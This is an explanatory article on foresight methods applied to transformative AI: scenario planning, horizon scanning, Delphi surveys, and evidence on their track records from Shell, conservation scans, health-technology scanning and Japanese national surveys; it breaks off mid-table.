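# Scenario Planning and Horizon Scanning for Transformative AI: Methods and Track Record

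## What scenario planning and horizon scanning are

Scenario planning and horizon scanning are methods that governments, companies and research institutes use to prepare for developments they cannot reliably predict. Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of how the future might turn out and check their plans against each one. Horizon scanners search systematically for early signs of developments that few people have yet recognised. Both methods belong to foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Since 2023, several public bodies have applied them to transformative AI, AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to the industrial revolution's.

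Officials use these methods because they must decide about AI before experts agree on what it will do, or when. A retraining scheme or a new benefit rule can take years to design, legislate and staff, so a government that wants one running by 2030 has to begin well before then. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consulted specialists for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and reported "high uncertainty and low confidence in their ability to predict" the pace of progress. On the evidence available in October 2025, they could not rule out either a plateau at roughly the capabilities of that time or systems that, by 2030, match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. Many people call that level artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions differ. Officials who wait for the experts to agree are choosing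 to keep the existing rules in the meantime.

### One question, five approaches

Suppose that a labour ministry wants to know how to prepare for AI by 2030.

It could ask for a forecast, a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, which anyone can later check against events. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts of the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the 69 economists who took part gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms all humans at many tasks. In that case, they expected participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. This forecast can be checked against the 2030 statistics only if progress is rapid.

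A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. It is usually part of a contrasting set and usually has no probability attached. In one scenario, firms might keep their staff and give them AI tools, while in another they might stop hiring school leavers and graduates. The ministry would then ask how each of its planned schemes would fare in both. Published sets on this subject include the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which combines advances in AI with trends in talent, and the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which treats labour displacement as a separate uncertainty.

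In a horizon scan, the ministry's staff would look for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous pieces of evidence that something important may be emerging. Karger and colleagues describe a good candidate in their review of earlier research. Among US workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other work after generative AI spread. Other researchers found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether the workers' firms had adopted generative AI, so the cause is in doubt. Scanners collect many such signals and then sift them. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) describe how 15 experts did this once a quarter at the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces. The experts rated about 100 signals, kept the 20 to 30 most relevant and debated those with managers.

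The ministry might also run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and may revise their own. It could ask forty economists, employers and AI engineers which occupations will shrink first, share the range of answers and the reasons for them, and ask again. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a famous participant to sway the group. Any differences that remain after several rounds show the ministry where experts still disagree after seeing each other's reasons.

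Finally, it could hold a tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis. A facilitator might tell officials from the labour ministry, the treasury and the benefits agency that three large insurers have dismissed their claims staff in a single week. The officials would then have to work out who can extend unemployment benefit, under which law, and how fast. The exercise would be worthwhile if two offices discovered that each had assumed the other held that power.

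In practice people mix these approaches. Hobbs and colleagues built their scenarios from interviews, a literature review, horizon scanning and extrapolated trends.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The usual defence of writing scenarios, even when forecasters can put a number on participation in 2030, rests on the difference between risk and deep uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities well enough to calculate with them. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gave oil exploration as an example of risk. Executives at Shell, where Pierre Wack led the scenario work, could not know what they would find when they drilled a well, but they had geological theory, records of similar rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the risk. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model.

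The future of work under AI looks like a case of deep uncertainty, and Karger and colleagues give some evidence for this. They found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what a given level of AI would do, rather than of how fast AI will progress. Even assuming the same rapid progress, economists' 80% range for US labour force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

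A few more years of employment records would probably settle some of what economists now dispute about young workers, so the Government Office for Science seems to go too far in holding that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. But the ministry has to act before those records exist.

Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, gives another reason to distrust forecasters' numbers. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but there have been no past transitions to transformative AI. The group still recommends using scenarios alongside forecasting, because most plans work in some scenarios and fail in others. A planner, such as a ministry with one budget, must therefore judge which scenarios are more likely. Neither the OECD's scenario set nor the British one comes with probabilities, so users have to supply their own,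 explicitly or implicitly.

Because a scenario set has no probabilities, it also cannot be scored like a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that participation will be below 62% in 2030. A common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster scores 0.04 if participation is below 62% and 0.64 if it is not, and lower is better. One score proves little, but an average over many questions separates good forecasters from poor ones. Comparing scenarios with the outcome is less informative. The OECD's four futures range from stalled to accelerating progress, so almost any 2030 will resemble one of them, and the resemblance will deserve little credit. Critics can still check afterwards whether the outcome fell outside the range the planners considered and whether the planners left out a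 decisive factor.

### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning began in government. Herman Kahn developed it in the 1950s at RAND, a research corporation that worked for the US military, and French officials took up a similar practice. Agencies in both countries used it for policies whose effects would last for decades (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In 1967, Wack and another Shell planner, Ted Newland, joined an exercise there that looked ahead to the year 2000, according to Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive.

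At that time, Shell planned from six-year forecasts. At its French company, Wack combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil regulations, into four scenarios, but they gave managers nothing to act on. He concluded that planners should first separate what is uncertain from what is "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet appeared. In his example, water from heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later.

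For oil, the predetermined element was a mismatch between exporting countries' reserves and their capacity to spend revenue. Demand for oil imports was climbing steeply. Saudi Arabia had the reserves to meet it but could not usefully spend the extra revenue, while Indonesia could have spent the revenue but lacked the reserves. Wack's team found no major exporter with ample reserves and ample capacity to spend, and inferred that producers would hold back supply and prices would jump.

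In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo and oil prices jumped. The documents support part of the story, which spread through business schools, that Shell had foreseen the crisis and was ready for it. In September 1972 Wack's team presented scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest oil price in Shell's January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. He recalls privately guessing $10 to $12 and says the actual rise was in line with expectation. If so, Shell's planners had the cause and direction right, but their date was about two years late and their highest price was little more than half the actual one.

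It is more doubtful that Shell was ready. By Wack's own account, "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentation. Schoemaker and Phadnis say the first scenarios "were ignored" because a small group of planners in London had written them without involving enough senior leaders. Wack believed that the revised scenarios of 1973, which portrayed Shell as a canoeist approaching rapids, changed managers' minds, and that the embargo convinced those who still doubted. The accounts also disagree about when the rapids first appeared in Shell's planning. Wack places them in 1973, before the embargo. Andersson says Shell's planners were working on them from 1971, and Jefferson traces the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the crisis began.

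The people who told the story also had a stake in it. Andersson describes a "mythologization" of scenarios that began with Wack's articles and continued when former Shell planners founded a consultancy that sold the technique. The archive also shows that Shell used its scenarios to influence outsiders, alerting British and American policymakers to the threat it saw in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Support inside the company came and went. According to the Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell came close to shutting the practice down at least three times.

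Even with better records, the Shell case would be weak evidence for scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues point out that a decision's outcome depends on many things besides the process behind it, so a good outcome does not prove that the process was sound. Shell is also only one company, and no one can observe how it would have fared in 1973 without scenarios. Comparing many firms does not fully solve the problem. One study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but strong firms may be more likely to adopt it. The Shell case does show that planners who study the main actors' interests can see a change of direction that an extrapolated trend would miss. Applying that lesson to AI requires further argument, because Wack's planners could count reserves and import needs, whereas the OECD's experts were unsure how far the forces behind recent AI progress would continue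 to drive it.

The method still spread, and by 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest US companies reported using it, according to Phadnis and colleagues. Governments set up their own foresight units, and the OECD now runs a network for them. The World Economic Forum's survey of practitioners for *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) drew 167 experts from 55 countries.

### Who does this work on AI

Britain's Government Office for Science writes AI scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, for use by every government department. The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit writes for member governments, and RAND runs crisis exercises on advanced AI. Outside government, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers policymakers five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" of stalled progress to an intelligence explosion. The World Economic Forum draws on corporate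 strategy chiefs and writes for both business and government.

Most people who write these scenarios will not make the decisions their scenarios are meant to inform. Shell's planners in London were in the same position. The Government Office for Science tries to narrow the gap between scenario writers and decision-makers by asking each department to work out what a scenario would mean for its own field.

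### Three tests of performance

Three tests of foresight are whether its output matched events, whether it changed its users' judgment, and whether it improved preparedness, meaning the plans, capabilities and authority an organisation has to respond when an event comes. People who praise or dismiss the field often switch between these tests without saying so, although the tests can give different results.

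Shell's 1972 scenarios matched events fairly well but had little effect on most of the company's decision centres. A less accurate scenario from 1971, which described a world with much more coal and nuclear power, had more influence. Jefferson says that this thinking led Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business, Gulf General Atomics, in 1973. The investment proved very costly, and Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

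Whether scenario planning appears to have improved judgment can depend on when it is assessed. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center by a long-serving insider. In 2006 the centre's leaders rejected scenarios that gave a large role to commercial spaceflight, which many of them thought unrealistic, so a questionnaire at the end of that year's retreat would have recorded a failure. Over the following years, however, they adopted one of the central ideas, that the centre should link NASA with commercial and international partners, and formed alliances to do so.

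Changing people's minds does not guarantee preparedness either. Labour ministry officials may leave a workshop convinced that mass layoffs are possible and still have no budget, legal power or staff to pay emergency benefits. A scenario can also leave the ministry better prepared even if the events it describes never happen, because a payment system built for an AI shock would work just as well in an ordinary recession.

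Preparing for a scenario can make it less accurate. The Government Office for Science leaves UK government action out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. If a ministry reads about widespread job displacement, retrains workers early and so prevents much of it, the scenario will look mistaken in 2030 because the ministry acted on it.

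## Horizon scanning: how emerging issues are found and how often the picks prove right

Planners can write scenarios about a development, or rehearse for it, only after somebody has noticed it. Most of the evidence on how well horizon scanners spot emerging issues comes from outside AI. One of the longest records is in nature conservation, where a panel led by the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland has listed emerging issues every year since 2009.

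The panel grew out of conservationists' failure to anticipate the environmental costs of biofuels. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union soon adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed these costs, which became apparent only much later. They thought the profession could have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking.

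### From 96 issues to 15

A scan starts with a decision about scope. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues limited their scan to issues that were little known among conservationists and could affect biodiversity within five to ten years. Britain's NIHR Innovation Observatory, a publicly funded unit at Newcastle University that scans for medical technology, sets its scope by how close a product is to patients. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* that its "emerging" horizon holds early ideas that show up in patents, press releases and funding calls, while products on its "imminent" horizon are already going through regulation. A labour ministry might ask for AI developments that could change hiring within five years and that most of its economists have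 not heard of.

The next step is to collect issues. Each of the 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers on the 2026 conservation panel submitted two to five. They drew on their own research and canvassed colleagues by email, on social media and in conversation, reaching an estimated 700 people. In total, they submitted 96 issues.

Much of what scanners collect turns out to mean nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) distinguishes weak signals from "noise", a random fluctuation or a fault in the detection system, and from a "blip", a real change that soon passes without much effect. A jump in online searches about conjunctivitis could be any of the three. A single observation rarely shows which it is, so scanners consider how much would be at stake if the signal were real, then look or wait for other data that fit.

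The conservation organisers then removed six issues about current cuts and shifts in funding, which they judged out of scope, and merged two pairs of near-duplicates. That left 88 issues for the panel to score.

Each panellist confidentially scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. People may tire and judge the last of the 88 issues carelessly, so the organisers gave panellists the list in one of three orders. They also converted each person's scores to ranks, because one panellist's 700 may be another's 400. They combine the ranks using the median, which Sutherland and Ockendon say they adopted in place of the mean to reduce bias. Suppose five people rank an issue 3rd, 5th, 6th, 8th and 80th. Its mean rank is 20.4, which might keep it off the list, but its median rank is 6. The median limits the influence of any one panellist who ranks an issue much lower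 or higher than the others do. This is a drawback in a search for weak signals, because a development that only one panellist understands may deserve that person's high score.

Before the discussion, the organisers screened the top-ranked issues again. They replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered, and they marked three as too familiar because more than 55% of the panel had heard of them. Panellists could argue for keeping a familiar issue or bringing back a low-ranked one, and did so once. Thirty-five issues remained.

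The panel debated each issue at a workshop in September 2025. Every panellist had examined four or five issues in advance, none of them their own submissions, so someone other than the submitter had studied each issue before the debate. After each debate the panellists scored the issue again, in what amounts to a modified Delphi survey. The 15 issues with the best median ranks were published. They include the fibre-optic cable that military drones leave behind in Ukraine, the effect of weight-loss drugs on farmland, and small machine-learning models that run on battery-powered sensors in remote places.

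The last step is to pass the results to someone who can use them. The conservation list is published in a journal for anyone to read, while health scanners usually have a particular customer. According to *Ready for the future?*, a review of European systems for scanning new medicines, England's scanning centre wrote mainly for NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, and NICE expected a short report at least 20 months before a product's launch. A deadline like that forces scanners to decide how early a warning must arrive to be useful.

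Sutherland and Ockendon put the conservation scan's annual budget at £9,000, which presumably leaves out most of the panellists' time. A ministry could afford to copy the scan, but it would first need to consider two features of the design.

The novelty rule excludes issues that are already widely known. For this reason, the 2026 list omits recent cuts to conservation funding, even though Sutherland and colleagues discuss the cuts' effects at some length. An AI scan run on the same rule would leave out whatever the newspapers had already covered, such as the threat to entry-level office jobs, so officials would be wrong to treat its output as a list of the biggest AI risks.

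The other problem is that each issue gets a single score. Sutherland and Ockendon say a good issue balances novelty against a realistic chance of having large effects, but the panel never records that chance separately. A low score might mean that an issue is improbable, minor or not new. Nobody can therefore check afterwards whether the issues that panellists thought more likely came true more often, as one could with a forecaster's predictions. A ministry could fix this by asking panellists to rate each issue's probability, impact and novelty separately.

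### What became of the first list

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) traced the 15 issues from the first scan, a decade earlier, through the scientific literature and the news. They judged that five had drawn widespread attention and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental monitoring with mobile sensors. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

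Of the 15 issues, 11 (73%) mattered if moderate effects count, and 5 (33%) did if only widespread effects count. Either rate is presumably higher than random picks from the speculative end of the literature would have achieved. The novelty rule makes the result more impressive, since the panel could not fill its list with threats that everyone already expected to grow.

The people who graded the issues had an interest in the outcome. Sutherland runs the scan and led the review, and at least three of the other eight authors, Erica Fleishman, Lloyd Peck and Mark Spalding, also sat on the 2026 panel. Their categories allow generous grading. Synthetic meat is in the top group, although no country approved the sale of meat grown from cells until Singapore did in December 2020, which suggests that publicity counted heavily. In an informal account, the organisers Sutherland and Ockendon write that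 "almost all" of the issues had grown in importance, but the review found that three of the 15 had not emerged. The review still has value because it reported failures that its authors could have left out, but grades from outsiders who did not know which issues the panel had picked would be more convincing.

Fifteen issues is also a small sample. If the issues are treated as independent draws, an observed rate of 11 in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 89%.

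The larger gap concerns what the panel failed to list. Researchers who evaluate searches use two measures:

- Precision is the share of the picks that were right, TP / (TP + FP), where TP counts true positives (picks that mattered) and FP counts false positives (picks that did not).
- Recall is the share of everything that mattered that the searchers picked, TP / (TP + FN), where FN counts false negatives, the things that mattered and that they missed.

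Suppose a labour ministry lists ten AI developments in 2026, and four of them turn out to matter by 2031. Its precision is 40%. If eight developments mattered in all, its recall is 50%. If forty did, the ministry missed 36 of them and its recall is 10%, though its precision is still 40%.

The 11 of 15 figure measures precision. To calculate recall, someone would have to list the conservation issues that became important between 2009 and 2019, preferably without having seen the scan, and count how many the panel had identified. Nobody has done that. It would be easier to check how many of the issues the 2009 panel rejected also became important. If half of them did, the voting added little to the first round of suggestions.

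Sutherland and Ockendon admit that they have "particularly struggled" to recruit people who understand a wide range of new technologies, which gives some reason to expect more misses in technology than in other areas. A panel can identify only the issues that its members and their contacts notice. A ministry scanning for AI developments would have an even harder time, because many of the people who know what is coming work for the companies building it.

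### A warning about superintelligence

The conservation panel's 2016 list included artificial superintelligence. Sutherland and colleagues revisited six of the 2016 issues for the 2026 edition and described this one as having "undergone a rapid development".

Whether it was a hit depends on how one interprets the panel's prediction. In their own summary, the 2016 panel pointed to possible applications of superintelligence and asked how anyone was taking the environment into account. As evidence of what happened next, they cite software that identifies species, processes images and sound recordings, and draws maps. These tools are useful but not superintelligent. The summary does not mention large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass public from late 2022. The panel would have struggled to name them, because Google researchers published the transformer, the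 design those models use, only in 2017.

The panel had the right general subject six or seven years early but did not identify the technology. A reader in 2016 who took the warning seriously would have had good reason to follow AI but hardly any idea of what to do about it. The entry falls short of the organisers' own standard, which is that the most successful issues are specific, like the spread of invasive lionfish in the Atlantic. It shows that scanners can get credit for events they did not foresee if their heading is broad enough, but one pick from one scan cannot show how scanners in general did on language models.

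Another issue from 2016 may look like a mistake only because governments acted, which can also happen with scenarios. The panel warned that melting sea ice would open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that rules out such fishing for at least 16 years took effect in 2021. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

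Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) concludes that scans should improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That standard is too lenient, because an organisation has limited time to prepare and will waste it on a list of developments that never happen. Graders can also fairly easily distinguish developments that people prevented from those that would not have happened anyway, because people who act to prevent something leave a record, in this case a treaty with ten signatories.

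### Hits and misses in health technology

Health services have done more to measure misses. They pay for scanning because a new drug or device can disrupt budgets and staffing, and they can check their predictions within a few years.

England's programme began in 1998 with a team at the University of Birmingham, later known as the National Horizon Scanning Centre. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, treated its predictions like the results of a medical test. The centre had predicted which technologies would have an impact, and three to five years later the researchers asked experts which ones actually had. They found:

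- a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 71%, meaning that the centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that proved important;
- a specificity of 73%, the share of unimportant technologies that it had correctly passed over;
- a positive predictive value (another name for precision) of 14%, so that only about one flagged technology in seven proved important;
- a negative predictive value of 98%, the share of passed-over technologies that did turn out to be unimportant.

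The centre was right about 70% of the time, both for technologies that proved important and for those that did not, but it still raised six false alarms for every true one because important technologies are rare. The four percentages are consistent only if about 6% of the technologies proved important. For 1,000 technologies, that works out roughly as follows.

| | Proved important | Did not | Total |
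|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 43 | 254 | 297 |
| Passed over | 17 | 686 | 703 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

False alarms outnumbered hits 254 to 43 because far more of the technologies were unimportant than important. The same table also makes the 98% somewhat less impressive, since a scanner who ignored every technology would have been right about 94% of them.

Simpson and colleagues considered this level of accuracy acceptable, and it may be for a health service. A false alarm means some extra reading for an analyst and a short briefing for an official, while missing a drug can have much more serious consequences. Scanners can miss less by flagging more, but they will also raise more false alarms. If the conservation panel had published all 96 of its issues, it would have missed less, but few people would have read the list.

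The 71% needs more caution than Simpson and colleagues' verdict suggests. So few technologies proved important that the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%. The calculation also leaves out any technology that the centre failed to notice, so the figure measures how well the centre sorted the technologies it found and is little evidence of how well it searched. Simpson and colleagues add that the centre's warnings may themselves have reduced some technologies' impact.

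The 14% and the conservation panel's 73% are not comparable. Sutherland's graders waited ten years, counted moderate effects and assessed a shortlist of 15. The health experts assessed everything the centre had rated, after three to five years. A ministry that wants to know what to expect from an AI scan can conclude from these figures only that the success rate depends heavily on how strictly graders define success.

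Two newer government programmes have published partial checks. In Spain, scanners for the national network of health-technology agencies identified 338 emerging technologies between 2016 and 2023. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, report from a preliminary analysis of the main sources that 31% of the technologies later received a full assessment, and that the scanners had identified each of them three years before its assessment. The share may rise, because technologies identified in 2022 or 2023 had had little time to reach that stage. But a full assessment shows that officials took an interest, which the scan itself may have prompted. The researchers also did not count the assessed technologies that the scanners had missed.

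Singapore's Agency for Care Effectiveness, which set up its scanning system in 2020, had identified 1,703 medical technologies by 2023. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared the 20 that the agency had assessed in depth with ten trends that Canada's equivalent agency had named in 2022. Fourteen of the 20, or 70%, fell within one of those trends. This measures agreement, not accuracy, because two agencies that read the same journals and talk to the same manufacturers could make the same mistakes. Some of Singapore's work also came after the Canadian list.

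These units find many AI technologies. Five of Singapore's 20 assessed technologies were AI tools for diagnosis, the largest group among the 14 that matched. An analyst at the Innovation Observatory scanning for AI technologies went through 1,727 clinical trial registry entries and kept 143. Colleagues have searched research funding calls for generative AI in the same way. But both units treat AI as a kind of medical product, so a scanner could spot a program that reads X-rays and have no reason to report a general-purpose model that can do the work of the hospital's billing office, its booking staff and much of the health ministry.

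Health scanners also get more advance notice than anyone scanning for transformative AI would. Medicines spend years in registered trials before they reach patients, and England's scanners held "pipeline meetings" with companies and could consult a database that the health department had created with the drug industry. The public has no comparable view of AI models in development, and a new model can reach millions of users within weeks of its announcement. Scanning for AI would therefore probably have a lower hit rate than health scanning, though nobody has measured the difference.

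### Scanning with language models

In a survey of 167 foresight experts by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, two-thirds used AI, and about 40% used it for horizon scanning. Respondents valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive work, though many doubted the quality of its output. For people who use it only for simple research tasks, a group that includes most respondents, the World Economic Forum estimates a speed gain of 10% to 15%. Only 7% of the benefits that users described concerned better quality or wider scope. The respondents came from the two organisations' own networks and a foundation in Dubai, so they may be keener on new methods than the average government analyst.

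Schmidt and colleagues at the Innovation Observatory have built two programs that automate parts of the procedure. One of them, SCANAR, takes a file of search queries from an analyst, sends each query to Google News, gathers up to 100 articles per query, and merges duplicates while counting how often each article appeared. It lists articles from near the top of Google's results first, and among those it ranks higher the ones that came up in several searches. Analysts previously copied results into spreadsheets by hand, one search at a time.

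The other program, AIDOC, helps with sifting. The analyst marks at least three records as relevant, and the program turns every text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then ranks the unread texts by how closely their vectors align with those of the relevant records. The analyst reads a batch from the top and marks more records, and the program sorts again. In a later version, a language model also checks each record against written criteria and adds a point to those it selects for inclusion. People still decide what is relevant, and neither program scores issues for impact.

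The team tested AIDOC by replaying 12 finished scans and four sets of journal articles from outside reviews, measuring how much reading an analyst could have skipped while still finding 95% of the relevant records. For example, an analyst who reached 95% after reading 300 of 1,000 records would have skipped 70%. The team then subtracted the 5% she could have skipped with the records in random order, leaving a saving of 65%. The version of AIDOC with a language model saved roughly 65% on average.

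In a real scan, however, an analyst does not know when she has reached 95%. When Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule for deciding when it is safe to stop, the saving fell to 20%, not far from the 10% to 15% that practitioners report.

The average includes one poor result that matters to anyone looking for weak signals. On a set of 1,262 news articles about quantum technology in healthcare, the basic version of AIDOC did no better than putting the articles in random order. With the language model's help, the saving rose to 29%. It reached 50% once the researchers removed the articles about distant or speculative uses and those only indirectly relevant, which had caused most of the errors. The program therefore did poorly on the sort of material that scanners most want to find. The experts in the survey similarly complained that AI draws on existing knowledge and has trouble with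 low-probability signals.

Schmidt and colleagues could not have found that AIDOC was better than an analyst, because they scored it against an analyst's decisions. A single person had chosen the relevant records in each of the Observatory's scans, so a program would have scored lower for ranking first an important record that the person had overlooked.

In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got around this by working backwards from what happened. They took 25 topics in AI research that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and searched earlier papers for research directions that had started small and then taken off. To qualify, a direction's share of attention in 2024 had to be at least 1.2 times its previous peak. Two of the researchers checked the 125 candidates by hand and kept 66. One was retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents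 before they answer. Seven AI systems then had to name the early signals for each topic, using evidence from 2023 or earlier.

The models did poorly. The best of them, DeepSeek-R1, found 18.5% of the signals with its ten most confident answers. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 10.1%.

The F1 score makes the systems look worse than they were. Zhou and colleagues asked for at least ten answers when there were only about two correct ones on average, so a system that found everything would still have scored no more than about 36%. The answer key was also incomplete. When two people reviewed a sample of 100 supposedly wrong answers, one judged 57% to be plausible weak signals and the other 49%. But some of the systems may have had help, since their training data ran past 2023, and all of them had information from the start about which topics would succeed, which a real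 scanner lacks. Stronger models than these seven were available by the end of 2026, and they might do better.

When the systems missed a signal, they had usually identified the right area but named a neighbouring problem, or described the right problem too broadly or too narrowly. The conservation panel made much the same mistake when it listed superintelligence. More searching helped only up to a point. One system covered 6.6% of the signals with no web searches, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searching, and 10.4% with unlimited searching.

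Zhou and colleagues compared the systems only with one another, so their results don't show whether people would have done better. Human panels might also score badly against such a strict key. A fair test would give experienced scanners and a current model the same evidence up to the same date, and have judges grade both lists without knowing which is which. The closest thing to such a test so far happened by accident, when Sutherland and colleagues were preparing the 2026 conservation workshop and realised that panellists had used generative AI to write two of the 96 submissions. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. That proves very little, because two submissions picked at random would both have failed about 71% of the time.

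Automation may turn out to be most useful for keeping a full record of what a scan retrieved. Under the Observatory's old routine, an analyst saved only the articles that seemed relevant, so no one could later check what she had passed over. SCANAR keeps every article it retrieves, along with the query that found it. If a ministry scanned for AI developments this way from 2026, then in 2031 it could check which of the important developments the search had missed and which an analyst had read about and rejected.

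## Delphi surveys of experts

A labour ministry can learn from a horizon scan that AI may take over a kind of work, but not when. Officials usually have to ask experts for dates, and a Delphi survey lets those experts learn from one another without meeting. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 1950s for military questions, according to *Foresight and Roadmapping Methodology*.

The organisers recruit a panel and write questions precise enough for everyone to agree later on whether the event has happened. Each expert answers alone. The organisers then work out the median answer and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. They ask the experts at either extreme for their reasons, and send everyone the figures and the reasons without names. Each expert may then keep or change their answer. The process repeats, and the organisers should decide in advance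 when to stop. They might set a fixed number of rounds, or stop once the median and the range barely change between rounds. Continuing until the experts agree is a worse rule, because it pressures people who may have good reasons to differ.

Delphi surveys keep experts' answers anonymous, but not necessarily their participation. When the UK Government Office for Science ran a Delphi for its *Drivers of technological needs project*, participants could know who else was involved but not how they had answered. The organisers reported the scores back at workshops, which makes it easier for experts to exchange reasons, but an expert who defends an unusual score aloud reveals that it was hers.

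### Five experts and one date

Suppose that the ministry asks five experts in which year a large insurer will first settle all its routine household claims without human help.

| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2031 |
| B | 2030 | 2032 |
| C | 2033 | 2033 |
| D | 2040 | 2036 |
| E | 2055 | 2045 |
| Median | 2033 | 2033 |
| Middle half | 2030–2040 | 2032–2036 |

After the first round, A explains that insurers are already running trials, and E explains that regulators will insist on a human signature. Everyone except C then moves their estimate towards the median, and the range containing the middle half of the answers narrows from ten years to four.

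Suppose the event happens in 2030. The median was three years late in both rounds. B gave the right year in the first round but changed it in the second, and the middle half of the answers included 2030 only in the first round. Officials who took the narrower range as a sign of better knowledge would have become more confident in the same wrong date.

Convergence can also be a good sign. If E knew of a regulation that the others had missed, the others would be right to move their estimates later. But the range narrows whether experts have learned something or just feel uncomfortable far from the average, so the organisers need to ask them why they changed their answers.

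### Evidence from a real second round

The fullest record of Delphi surveys comes from Japan, which has run a national one about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the science ministry's research institute, took over with the fifth survey. For the twelfth, expert committees drafted about 836 "topics", short statements of what science or technology might achieve by 2055. Experts rated each topic's importance and said when they expected it to be achieved. According to NISTEP's invitation to the 12th survey (2024), only people who answered the first questionnaire that summer would receive the second.

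*Analysis of "Future Perspectives by Field"* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) examined how answers changed in the second round of an earlier survey, which covered 932 topics in 2014. The range of expected dates narrowed for about half the topics, and the median date moved for about a fifth, typically to two or three years later. Respondents kept 85% of their dates for when a technology would become feasible, moved 11% closer to the most common answer and moved 4.7% further from it, so a small number of revisions made the panel look more united.

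The number of experts fell from 4,309 to 1,933 between the rounds, and the dropouts alone could have produced some of the narrowing. But the range also narrowed for 40% to 50% of topics among experts who answered both rounds. Yokoo and Koshiba did not test whether the revised dates were more accurate, and most of those dates were still in the future.

The large totals also make the survey look stronger than it is. Respondents chose which subfields to answer on, so the average topic received only 29 answers in the second round. Around 60% of respondents rated their own expertise on a topic as low.

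NISTEP also had doubts about convergence. Just before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, a few respondents to the national survey, which NISTEP did not yet run, suggested that such a breakthrough might come early, but their view was lost in the aggregate results. For the 2014 survey, NISTEP therefore based its main analysis on the first round, which respondents completed before seeing the group's answers. It returned to two rounds, with reservations, to gather evidence on emerging issues. Yokoo and Koshiba thought repetition could still help there if enough qualified people answered both times.

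### Fifty years of Japanese predictions

In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011), Yokoo reports that around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. Expert panels sorted the topics into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". A topic counted as "partially realized" if some of its contents had come about, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others.

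Most of the 70% comes from that middle category. The figures below, from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), show the status of the forecasts roughly 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
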